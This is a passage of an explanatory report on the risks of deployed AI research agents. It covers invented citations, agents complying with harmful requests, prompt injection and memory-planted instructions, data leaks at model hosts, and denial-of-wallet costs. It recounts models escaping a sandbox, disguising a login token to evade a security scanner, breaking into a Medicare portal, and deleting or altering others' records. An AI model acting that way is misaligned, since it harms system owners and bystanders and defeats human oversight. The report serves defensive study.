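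Websites can also show an AI agent a different page from the one that people see. Criminals have long used this trick, known as cloaking, to deceive search engines. A reader who followed the agent's citation would find a harmless page without the claim and might conclude that the agent had made it up. The same could happen if a moderator had since deleted the planted comment. Luo and colleagues recommend fetching cited pages again from an independent location and comparing the results, but none of the studies in their survey specifically examined cloaking against research agents. If the agent saved a copy of each page it read, an investigator could at least see what the report was based on.

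## Harm without an outside attacker

A research agent can cite a page that never existed even if nobody has tampered with its sources. It can also write a dangerous report because its own user asked for one, or break into a website while trying to answer a harmless question.

### Invented references

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured how often AI systems cite web addresses that don't exist. The study used existing answers from ten commercial systems to 100 research questions in Chinese and English, on subjects such as finance and technology. Two were research agents, one from Google and one from OpenAI, and the other eight were chat models with web search.

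The researchers tested each link automatically. They counted a link as dead if it returned an error or failed to connect, except where the site was probably just blocking automated visitors. They then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive held a copy, the page had once existed and the link was only out of date. If it held none, they counted the link as invented:

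Invented links = dead links − outdated links

The last column of the table multiplies the number of links in an average answer by the share that were invented.

| System | Links per answer | Dead links | Invented links | Invented links per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's research agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 113.1 | 18.5% | 13.3% | About 15 |
| OpenAI's research agent | 41.2 | 10.1% | 3.5% | About 1.4 |
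| Eight chat models with search, combined | About 10 | 6.8% | 4.8% | About 0.5 |

Together, the two research agents invented 10.7 percent of their links, more than twice the rate of the chat models. But Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of those links, so the combined figure mostly reflects one product. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share of its links than six of the eight chat models did, but its reports still contained more invented links than a typical chat answer because they contained so many links overall.

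Rao and colleagues suspect that an agent that rewrites its material over many steps may combine parts of real web addresses into a plausible false one. OpenAI's agent may avoid this by citing only pages it has opened. The researchers could not check either explanation without access to the companies' systems.

The archive is incomplete, so a real page missing from it counts as invented. This error would make the rates too high, although Rao and colleagues call them conservative. Both agents date from 2025, and their successors may do better or worse.

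In a second test, three chat models with search (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answered 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields, and 8.2 percent of their 168,021 links were dead. Business had the lowest rate, 5.4 percent, and theology the highest, 11.4 percent. Differences within a single model could be larger. For Claude, 4.0 percent of links were dead in mathematics and 17.4 percent in medicine. A company that tested a system on market questions could therefore overestimate how well it would handle medical ones.

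A link may work but lead to a source that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. Luo and colleagues cite a 2023 study of AI search engines in which citations fully supported only about half of the engines' sentences. These citation errors take longer to find than dead links.

### References that reached a court and a client

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a court penalized a New York lawyer in 2023 for submitting a brief that cited invented court decisions. Rao and colleagues report that ChatGPT had produced the citations. OpenAI did not introduce its research agent until 2025, so the citations came from a chat model.

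A case from 2025 is harder to classify. Academics found references to nonexistent works in a $439,000 report by the consulting firm Deloitte on welfare compliance, according to *Government of Australia*, the AI Incident Database's list of incidents that affected the Australian government. The report also misstated a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version and gave the government a partial refund.

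The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a "tool chain" built on GPT-4o for part of the work, according to the news report *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*. Deloitte did not say that AI had caused the errors. A tool chain could be anything from a chat model with a few added functions to a full research agent. The case therefore shows what invented references can cost a firm, but the kind of system that wrote them is unknown. The department said the review's recommendations had not changed.

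The academics found the errors only after the client had received the report. A program can catch many invented links before the user sees the answer. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and let them correct their citations on 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged, and 7.5 percent of its final links were still dead.

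The checker also could not classify 10 to 20 percent of the links, often because the site had a paywall or blocked automated visits. It would not have caught Deloitte's misstated judgment, and it can't test a printed reference that has no link. A person has to check these, preferably before the report leaves the firm. After that, the people most likely to notice a false reference are specialists who know the literature.

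### Dangerous requests from the user

Developers train chat models to refuse to help with serious wrongdoing. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, tested whether a model still refuses when it runs inside a research agent. In their first test, they put 313 undisguised harmful requests to several open models directly, and then to WebThinker, an open-source research agent, running on each of those models.

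They measured compliance in two ways. The simpler method counted an answer as compliant if it contained none of the usual refusal phrases. The other used a second language model to judge whether the answer was a refusal. The table shows the share of answers that each method did not count as refusals, for four of the seven models.

| Model | Phrase count, chat | Phrase count, agent | Judge, chat | Judge, agent |
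|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 7% | 49% | 0% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 2% | 73% | 1% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10% | 55% | 1% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16% | 77% | 1% | 10% |

By both methods, all seven models refused less often as agents, but the size of the change is much less certain. For Qwen2.5-72B, the phrase count suggests that the agent complied with three quarters of the requests, while the judge's figure is one in ten. The judge's figures are probably the better guide, because a long report may contain no stock refusal phrase and still withhold what the user wanted. The agent's design also matters. With QwQ-32B inside a different open-source agent, MiroFlow, the judge's figure for the same requests was 16 percent instead of 42.

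### How splitting a task hides its purpose

Suppose an employee wants material for blackmailing an official at the valve maker. A chat model will probably refuse this request because its purpose is clear. A research agent may split it into smaller tasks, such as summarising the official's career, business interests and past lawsuits. Each task is a normal part of due diligence, and the step that carries it out may never receive the original request.

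Chen and colleagues tested this explanation on QwQ-32B. When they asked the harmful questions directly, the model answered 9.9 percent of them without a refusal phrase. When they also told it that it was, for instance, a planner or a writing assistant, the rate rose to between 13 and 22 percent. When they gave it the tasks each role would receive after the agent had divided up the question, the rate was between 51 and 76 percent. Dividing the work therefore had a much larger effect than assigning a role.

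Two probes, which are simple classifiers, also tracked the model's internal activity as it worked. One estimated whether the model was heading towards a refusal, and the other whether the material was harmful. On data not used in training, the probes were right 89 and 91 percent of the time. The harmfulness probe rated the material as neutral during the web searches but as clearly harmful by the writing stage, while the signs of a refusal stayed weak. The hidden purpose therefore explains only part of the problem, because the model kept writing after the harm had become visible.

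Another comparison added the agent's parts one at a time. By the judge's count, QwQ-32B complied with 7 percent of requests in chat, although the paper's main results give zero. A role, web access and long examples together raised the figure to 23 percent, and the complete multi-step agent reached 42 percent. Without web access, the agent refused about as rarely, but its reports contained less harmful detail. The multi-step design seems to weaken the refusals, while the searches make the reports more useful to a wrongdoer.

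### Newer models and safeguards

Better safety training reduces the problem. Chen and colleagues later tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, inside WebThinker. By the judge's count, it refused every request in chat and complied with 10 percent as an agent. When the researchers disguised the purpose of the requests, compliance rose to 51 percent. A user who means harm has good reason to disguise a request, so the 10 percent figure may understate the risk.

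The paper also scores how much harmful, usable detail an answer contains. GPT-5.4 scored 1.69 in chat, although the judge had counted all its answers as refusals, and 1.99 as an agent. The score evidently reflects something besides harmful help, so this small rise means little. The same problem affects the score of 1.26 for NemoClaw, an agent framework tested with a smaller version of GPT-5.4. NemoClaw's guardrails mainly restrict what an agent can reach and send, and do not check whether its writing is dangerous.

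All these results come from one team. For commercial research agents such as Google's, the paper gives individual examples but no success rates, so it can't show how often such a product would write a report that its chat version would refuse to write.

Chen and colleagues also used their harmfulness probe as a safeguard that checks the agent's work after each stage and stops the run if too many stages look harmful. On the 313 requests, this lowered the judge's figure for QwQ-32B from 42 to 5 percent. They warn that it may also stop legitimate research, such as a doctor's study of drug abuse, but they did not measure how often.

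The user is the wrongdoer here, so they will not report the result. The provider can detect the problem while the agent is working by comparing the original request with the plan and the draft. Checking the complete draft is especially important because the harm may be visible only after the agent has put the pieces together. An employer can usually only find the request in a log afterwards, if the product keeps one. If a person runs an open model on their own computer, they can leave out these checks, and nobody else may be watching.

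### Overstepping a harmless task

An agent can also go beyond what an honest user asked for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two such cases from the company's internal use of a new model that can work alone for very long periods.

In one case, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps, as part of a public contest. OpenAI told it to post the results only to Slack, the company's messaging tool. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for software. Its sandbox, a closed environment for testing, should have blocked the submission. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one found a weakness after an hour and got out. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already copied the method.

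The contest's organisers had written the instructions in good faith for a different audience, whereas in a prompt injection attack someone plants text to exploit the same confusion.

In the other case, the model had a problem to solve and found that other systems had already submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to get them from the servers that ran the test. When a security scanner blocked its login token, the model disguised the token so that the scanner no longer recognised it. It described this in its comments to the user. Anyone reading the log would have seen the problem, but the scanner checked only one action at a time.

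OpenAI paused the model and built a monitor that follows the whole run. If the monitor detects signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can stop the session and alert the user. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and it trained this one to retain them better. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, though it gives no rates. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but a company's security staff might take one of those cases more seriously: a model connected to other running machines without a good reason and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees.

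### The Medicare portal

The best-documented case with a real victim began with a typical research question. News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent had to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. When the agent had trouble getting the figures, it took steps that nobody had authorised. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that the company's models accessed several government websites without authorisation during training and evaluation.

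According to a statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI uses such questions in training because its users might ask them, and it expects the models to answer from published statistics. The model was experimental and ran without the full set of safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from e-mails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public page, without an account or password.

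The agent retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. The company also told Services Australia in its first e-mail that there was no evidence of access to credentials, but in a later statement it listed credentials among the things the agent retrieved.

OpenAI's models also went beyond normal use of the web at other agencies. In Victoria, they found an exposed access key and used it to query the health department's reporting system. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this information should have been accessible. This is a real difficulty for an agent whose job is to find information, because a badly protected page can look much like a public one. An agent that treats everything it can open as permitted will eventually open something it shouldn't.

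#### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It found the breach while reviewing billions of earlier runs, which it began doing after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, and then e-mailed an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there saw the e-mail almost 36 hours later.

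Services Australia had not detected the access on its own. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). An ordinary user might have noticed even less, because if the agent had found the spending figure, the user would have received a correct answer to a reasonable question.

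A provider can respond faster if it watches the agent while it works. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that an alarm now sounds when a model under test uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said this had allowed the company to report another improper access to the state government of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). In November, Australia said it would require AI companies to report such incidents immediately, but the announcement did not specify penalties or a timetable.

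### Research products with fewer tools

A finished research product is less likely to break into a server. Most research agents can only read the web, as Luo and colleagues point out, so they do harm mainly through their reports. A product that can only search, open pages and read connected files lacks some of the means the Medicare agent had. It should also have safeguards the experimental model lacked.

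The difference is shrinking, however, because newer products combine research with actions such as sending e-mails, filling in forms and writing code. In the supplier review, the agent might find a colleague's password for the valve maker's customer portal in the mailbox. An agent that can fill in forms, unlike one that can only search and read, could log in and might treat the order records there as one more useful source. The purchasing manager would then have entered a supplier's private system without knowing it. Read-only access also gives incomplete protection, since some badly designed sites release data or carry out an action when a visitor opens a particular address.

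The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, described an AI assistant whose user wanted places in gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. This was not a research agent, and we can't tell from a single case how often such things happen. But the assistant needed only a goal and the ability to change someone else's records to overstep its task, not a secret training run or an unreleased model.

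In a commercial product, the user can often see the agent's actions in the activity history, but usually only after they have happened. The provider or the employer can require the user's approval before the agent logs in, sends a message or changes a record. The user then has a chance to stop the action, if the request makes clear what the agent is about to do.

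## Why wide use multiplies the damage

An attack that almost never affects a single user can affect a large company several times a year because its staff run their agents so often. A successful attack can also do more harm when many people share a model, a file store or a supplier.

### How many people use agents

Companies rarely publish details of the agents they run. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who build them and analysed 86 systems in regular use or on trial. The systems covered 26 fields, and each could belong to more than one. The most common fields were technology (48 percent), finance and banking (44 percent) and corporate services (42 percent). Hundreds of people used 43 percent of the systems, while 26 percent served between tens of thousands and more than a million users a day. Employees were the main users of about half.

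The survey counts agents of every kind, including ones that prepare insurance approvals or sort software faults, so it can't show how many companies use research agents. The researchers recruited many participants through their own networks and at events for agent developers, and they warn against treating the percentages as estimates for the whole economy. They collected the answers in 2025, and use has probably grown since.

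In 68 percent of cases, the surveyed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, whereas a research agent may run dozens of searches unsupervised. But 15 of the 20 teams interviewed had agents that could work in the background, and some processed requests in batches every hour or overnight. A company that schedules research this way can multiply its runs without adding users.

### Expected incidents

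A simple model shows why the number of runs matters:

Expected incidents = runs × chance that a run meets planted content × chance that the attack then works

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 0.5 percent of runs encounter planted content and that 1 percent of those attacks succeed. That would mean one incident per 20,000 runs.

If one run in 20,000 causes an incident, someone who runs an agent 20 times a month can expect one incident in about 83 years. A company with 10,000 runs a month can expect one every two months. Each run is equally safe in both cases, and an employee who says the agent has never caused them trouble is probably right.

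The same arithmetic limits what a company can learn from a trial. If 50 employees each run the agent 20 times in a month, there is a 95 percent chance that they see no incident in those 1,000 runs. The trial can show whether the reports are useful, but the employees would probably also see no incident with an agent that was several times more dangerous.

The real values could differ greatly from the assumed ones. Rall and colleagues found that an attack's chance of success depends heavily on the AI model. It is even less certain how often agents encounter planted content in ordinary research, and that rate could change. As more companies rely on research agents, a planted page can reach more victims, which gives attackers more reason to write one. The risk model leaves this out, so it may understate how quickly the risk grows with use.

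### Why incidents come in clusters

The model gives an average, but two companies with the same average can have very different patterns of incidents. Incidents happen one at a time if each run uses different sources and each attack succeeds or fails independently, but runs that all depend on the same thing can fail together.

The table applies the assumed values to 10,000 runs a month. In the second row, there is a 0.5 percent chance each month that a planted page gets into a source that every run reads. If it does, the attack works in 1 percent of runs. In the third row, the runs also share a model that either always follows the planted instructions or never does. The expected number of incidents is 0.5 a month in every row.

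| What the runs share | Chance of any incident in a month | Number of incidents in a month that has any |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | Usually 1 |
| Their sources | 0.5% | About 100 |
| Their sources and the model's reaction | 0.005% | 10,000 |

A real company will fall somewhere between these extremes, but they show why a record without incidents can mislead. A company whose runs share a source might see no incidents for 17 years and then have about 100 in one month, while one with independent runs would soon see small incidents and could learn from them.

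There is good evidence that agent runs share sources and models. In the WARP tests, different questions on a topic often led an agent to the same few pages. Of the 20 teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed commercial models, and 10 of these named a model from Anthropic or OpenAI. Thousands of companies may therefore have agents with the same weakness, even though each company wrote its own instructions.

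In the survey, 59 percent of the systems used more than one model, but this doesn't necessarily spread the risk. The interviewed teams mostly did it to save money, to handle speech or to keep old software working. If one run passes through three models, an attacker may need to fool only one of them.

One repair to a shared service can also protect everyone who uses it. When OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak, its customers did not have to install anything. A shared service is therefore most dangerous after an attacker finds a flaw and before the provider repairs it.

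### Access inherited from the employee

An agent that uses connectors usually has the permissions of the employee who set them up, which are rarely limited to what a single task needs. The purchasing manager in the supplier review may still be able to open folders from a previous job, or files that a colleague shared with the whole company by mistake. Most people never look at such files, but an agent's search can find them in seconds.

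The security company Check Point calls an assistant in this position a "coerced insider", according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. An outsider can use untrustworthy text to make the model misuse access that the company gave it for good reasons, without breaking into the company or corrupting the model.

The risk to a file rises with the number of people who can open it. Suppose 200 employees can open the spreadsheet with the price ceiling, and each runs an agent 20 times a month. At the assumed rates, an attacker would gain control of an agent with access to the spreadsheet 0.2 times a month. If only ten employees could open it, the figure would be 0.01. The attacker would still have to make the agent look for the right file, but could target whichever of the 200 employees was easiest to reach.

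Developers often give an agent to employees before offering it to customers. The teams interviewed by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues said this reduces risk, because mistakes have smaller consequences inside the company and staff can check the results. That makes sense for errors in the agent's answers, but it may be the wrong order for data theft, since an employee's agent can usually reach far more private material than a customer's can.

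### Instructions that stay in memory

Some assistants have a memory, in which they save notes about the user to add to later conversations. If an attacker gets an instruction into these notes, the model receives it again in new sessions, even after the user has deleted the e-mail or file it came from.

Radware did this in a variant of ZombieAgent. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* describes the result as a "persistent spy" in the user's account. An instruction that arrives through one connector, such as Gmail, can therefore stay active when the user later works with another, such as Google Drive.

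Like Radware, the security company Tenable found this kind of weakness. Its report *HackedGPT* lists seven flaws and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including ways to make an attack persist and to extract private information from the user's memories. Memory can therefore both preserve an attacker's instruction and contain the information the attacker wants to steal.

In the model above, each incident ends with the run in which it happens, but a note that an attacker plants in an agent's memory can affect later runs. If a user with 20 runs a month overlooks the note for three months, one successful attack can affect 60 runs. Changing the password, the usual response to a hacked account, may not help because it doesn't delete the note.

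Neither company's work shows how often planted notes occur in real accounts, and users have little reason to look for them if their agents still give normal answers.

### Requests passed between agents

Companies increasingly let one agent use another's output. For example, a research agent might write a report that a second agent uses to draft letters to suppliers. Even if each agent follows its own rules, the two together can break the company's rules.

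*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) calls this a context-fragmented violation. In its example, a development department is working on a secret project called Titan. The department's agent writes in an internal log that it has fixed a fault in the Titan module, which it is allowed to do. The marketing department's agent, which has orders to keep customers informed, reads the log and e-mails the good news to customers. Nobody has told it that the name Titan is secret.

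The paper defines the problem with two conditions. *G*₁, *G*₂ and so on stand for the information each department's agent has, and *G* stands for all the information the company has.

- Each agent's action is permitted when someone checks it against that agent's own knowledge, *G*₁ or *G*₂.
- The whole series of actions is forbidden when someone checks it against *G*.

A better check inside the marketing department therefore can't reliably solve the problem. The marketing agent would see the same log entry if Titan were a public product, in which case the e-mail would be harmless. To tell the two situations apart, the check needs a fact from the development department.

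Labels such as "secret" are often lost when agents pass information to one another, because each agent summarises or rephrases what it receives. Wu and Gong give the example of a repair to Project Titan's login system. One agent describes it as work on a "flagship project", and the next only mentions better login security. A filter that searches for the word "Titan" would find nothing. The example also shows how hard it is to decide what to block, because the final version reveals almost nothing. Blocking it because of its origin would protect very little and frustrate the marketing department.

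Wu and Gong built 200 test cases, 160 of which contain a violation. In some, information passes through two or three agents before it leaves the company. In others, an agent combines several harmless facts into a sensitive one, as in the mosaic effect. They also tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on work that involved several agents. The models broke the company's rules in 14 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the model, and did so more often when information moved between departments.

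The researchers designed the test situations to produce violations, so these rates are a poor guide to a normal working day. Both researchers work for Atlassian, which makes office software, and the paper proposes their own system as the remedy. Even so, the best model failed in about one case in seven, which suggests that a company can't rely on a capable model to guess rules nobody has given it.

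The supplier review could go wrong in the same way. The research agent may correctly name the unannounced machine in a report for the purchasing committee. Another agent that requests quotes might then copy the name into messages to three valve makers. No attacker would be involved, and the research agent's own log would show nothing improper.

### A hidden channel between ChatGPT accounts

Providers normally keep their customers' data apart, but the customers share the same underlying systems. On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research published *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, which describes a channel between ChatGPT accounts that should have been isolated from each other.

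ChatGPT can run small programs while it works on a request. OpenAI puts each account's programs in a container, a closed compartment without direct internet access. When the programs need additional software, they get it from a store inside OpenAI's network that all the containers use. The containers could not contact each other directly, but, as TechRadar explains, one could attach text to an item in the store, and a container belonging to any other account could read it.

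An attacker could leave instructions in this store and then get a victim to use a prompt or shared conversation that told ChatGPT to look for them. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT took email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session through the same store. This happened in one ordinary exchange, and the victim received a normal answer.

The victim had to accept something from the attacker, so the flaw did not let attackers access any account at will. An attacker could steal only the contents of the chat from a victim with no connectors, but each connected service exposed its own data as well.

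As with ShadowLeak, the victim's employer could not have seen the theft on its own network. Even a strict list of permitted websites would not have stopped it, because the data moved from one part of OpenAI's systems to another.

According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*, the channel no longer worked when Check Point finished its report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had retired the store involved. This was the second such discovery within six months. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described a hidden path from ChatGPT's containers to the public internet, through which a single malicious prompt could leak messages and uploaded files. Check Point suspects that other AI platforms have similar weaknesses, but these reports demonstrate them only in ChatGPT.

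A company can create its own shared weak point. Many companies send all their AI requests through a gateway, a program that passes each request to the right model and holds the access keys for all the models. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on a gateway called LiteLLM, in which the attackers used a flaw to run commands inside the gateway and then collected the credentials it held. They did not need to deceive a model or an employee. One break-in could expose the keys for every agent behind the gateway.

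### Marked prompts at model hosts and resellers

The company that offers an AI product may not run the model behind it. Developers often use a service such as OpenRouter, which forwards requests for many models to other companies. These companies, called inference providers or hosts, run the models on their own computers. Some resell another company's service, so a prompt may reach companies the customer doesn't know about.

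This matters especially for research agents, because the host receives both the user's question and the e-mails and contract clauses that the agent has collected.

The security company Dragos tested what happens to such data. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), its research chief, HD Moore, reports on two million prompts that contained traps. Each prompt held a unique web address and false access keys for an empty account at Amazon's cloud service, AWS (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026). Moore sent each secret only once, to a single provider (UA.News, *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*). If someone later used a key, he knew which prompt it came from and which provider had received it.

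Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the test ran from July to November 2026 and found problems at three kinds of provider.

- **Hosts with a security breach.** Data from at least three companies that run models had reached attackers. In the worst case, the attackers took a couple of hundred keys, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests.
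- **Marketplace resellers.** Several resellers could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging functions. They did not have to break any protection to do so.
- **Providers that ignored privacy settings.** Some companies in the United States passed prompts on to Chinese AI organisations. Someone opened one planted address months after Moore had sent it, and another turned up in a company's internal chat in China.

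Many hosts offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store prompts and answers after processing a request. The test casts doubt on some of these promises. UA.News reports that systems at one Chinese AI laboratory opened the planted addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. Among prompts that asked for no data collection or zero retention, the share was about two thirds.

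The method gives strong evidence that a leak happened, because a key that existed in only one prompt is very unlikely to turn up elsewhere by accident. It gives weaker evidence of how much ordinary text was stolen. Thieves look for access keys because they can use them at once, and a stolen key doesn't show whether they also read a contract in the same prompt. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' prompts along with the planted ones.

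OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) states that the research revealed no breach of the company's own systems. OpenRouter removed three providers, notified customers who might be affected, and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 model services, some only as a precaution. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named the three providers.

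Three hosts published their own explanations, which ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarises. They describe very different failures:

| Host | What it says happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed an access key, and an outsider downloaded stored samples of prompts | Samples from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker broke into a server that handled requests from OpenRouter and took credentials | 21 to 22 October, possibly until 8 November |
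| Novita | A configuration error sent some requests to the official service of MiniMax, the Chinese company that made the model | 28 May to 11 November |

ENTER.CO also says these are the three providers OpenRouter removed, but OpenRouter had not confirmed this by 1 December. According to Together AI, a mistake by one firm's coding agent leaked other firms' prompts, which shows how risks can multiply across companies.

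These breaches affected companies that host or resell models, so they are not evidence about products such as ChatGPT or Gemini, whose makers run the models themselves. But a company that buys a research agent from a smaller supplier may not know which hosts that supplier uses, and a breach at one host can affect many suppliers at once.

### Agents that employees install themselves

An employee can also install an agent without asking the company. On a work laptop, the agent may be able to use whatever the employee can, including files, saved passwords and websites where the employee is already logged in. The employee also chooses the model. Services such as OpenRouter make this easy because one access key gives access to hundreds of models, but someone who accepts the default settings may never find out which host receives the prompts. Cybernews quotes Dragos as warning that if customers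 don't make the decision about where their prompts go, "the lowest price will make it for you".

The employer then sees only part of its own risk. If it knows of 2,000 runs a month and its staff make another 8,000 with their own agents, the model predicts 0.1 incidents a month from the known runs and 0.5 from all 10,000. Because the employer never examines most of the runs, it may conclude that its rules work well.

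An employer may also miss a warning. OpenRouter notified its customers after the Dragos report, but if an employee had opened the account privately, the notice went to the employee. Unless the employee passed it on, the employer would not have known that it had to replace passwords or tell a business partner about a leak.

Repairs can also be slower for agents that people install themselves. When OpenAI changes ChatGPT, the change reaches all its users, but someone who installed an agent may have to update it and may not follow news about its flaws.

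Security staff can see which sites an agent on a work laptop contacts, but not those a cloud agent visits. This only helps if they know what to look for, so Check Point advises companies to find out which AI tools their employees use and which accounts those tools can reach, TechRadar reports.

### Attacks that run up costs

Even without stealing data, an attacker can waste a user's money by making an agent repeat its work, because each search and each call to the model costs money. Security researchers call this "denial of wallet", after denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website until it stops working.

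It was the most successful attack in *Agent-Fence*, the comparison of agent designs by Puppala and colleagues. These four types of attack had the highest average rates:

| Attack | What goes wrong | Average break rate |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of wallet | The agent runs up unnecessary costs | 62% |
| Authorisation confusion | The agent acts on the authority of someone who has none | 54% |
| Retrieval poisoning | The agent relies on planted passages | 47% |
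| Planning manipulation | Outside material changes the agent's plan | 44% |

Two of the eight designs were research agents. On average, attacks succeeded against them in 39 and 36 percent of runs, which put them in the middle of the group. Authorisation confusion tended to occur with attacks that changed the agent's goal or took over its tools. That fits the coerced insider problem, since an agent that misjudges who may give it orders will also misuse the access it has inherited.

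The exact rates are doubtful because they conflict with another table in the paper. That table marks the designs in which an attack worked in at least 30 percent of runs under standard settings. For denial of wallet, it marks only three of the eight designs. Even if the attack always worked on those three and worked in almost 30 percent of runs on the other five, the average would be 56 percent, not the reported 62. For authorisation confusion, the table marks only one design, so the average could not exceed 39 percent. The averages may leave out some designs, which would explain the difference. Until that is clear, the order of the attacks is more useful than the numbers.

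An attack with a high success rate can still do little damage. Suppose a research run normally costs $2 and planted content raises that to $20. If 50 of a company's 10,000 monthly runs encountered such content, and the attack worked every time, the company would lose $900 a month. One stolen contract could cost far more. Limits on time and searches reduce the loss further, and Puppala and colleagues found that agents were much less exposed when they could not keep retrying a failed step.

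An attacker who steals an access key can run up a much larger bill than one who slows down an agent. According to UA.News, the thieves in the Dragos test tried to switch on AI models in the AWS accounts that the planted keys belonged to, and added their own users so they could return. Dragos had left those accounts empty, but in a real customer's account, the thieves could have used the models at the customer's expense until somebody noticed the charges.

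## Which deployments are most exposed

An organisation's risk from a research agent depends less on its industry than on how it sets the agent up, so a hospital's risk can be closer to a bank's than to another hospital's. Five factors matter most: how sensitive the data the agent can access is, how much of its source material outsiders can write, how many ways it can send data out, how much harm a wrong report would do, and how likely someone is to notice a failure.

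### Five factors

Sensitivity depends on everything the agent can open, including files the task doesn't need, because an injected instruction or a careless search can lead the agent to use any of them. How long the data stays sensitive also matters. The price ceiling in the supplier review loses most of its value once the firm has signed the contract, and the firm can change a leaked password. A leaked diagnosis stays sensitive because the patient has no way to change it.

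Outsiders can write more of what an agent reads than one would expect from its list of connectors. Anyone can send email to a mailbox, and a company's file store usually holds PDFs from suppliers, customers and competitors. The danger grows when one of these outsiders would benefit from a particular answer, or when few independent sources cover the subject.

Data can leave an agent through search queries, page visits, images in an answer and messages to other agents. Data can also leak from an agent without web access. The agent may run on another company's servers, and it can show data to a colleague who has no right to see it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy research on AI agents that work with data, calls it "over-return" when an agent answers a database question with more records than the person asking is allowed to see.

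The harm from a wrong report depends on what people do with it and whether they can undo it. A merger, for example, is harder to reverse than the purchase of a vacuum cleaner. A delay between the report and the decision helps if someone uses the time to check the report.

Detection is slow even for ordinary data breaches. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary of a study of 602 breaches, reports that breaches took an average of 247 days to identify and contain. Those that took longer than 200 days cost $5.65 million on average, compared with $4.32 million for those resolved faster. Slow detection may not explain the whole difference, since large breaches may also take longer to contain. A leak through an agent's searches is probably harder to find than a break-in because the agent is supposed to search.

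How an organisation sets up an agent also affects whether people can notice and undo a failure. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and separates cases in which the user took part in each step from cases in which the system worked alone between check-ins. All 12 kinds occurred in both groups, but with different consequences. When the system worked alone, the consequences included actions that nobody could reverse and harm to people who had never used the agent.

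In one of these incidents, Amazon's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. In another, a Replit programming agent deleted a company's live database, and the founder found out only afterwards. Neither agent was doing research. The study also relies on incidents that became public, so it can't show how often each kind of failure happens. But it supports judging a deployment by its permissions and checkpoints as well as its model.

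### Low, medium and high exposure

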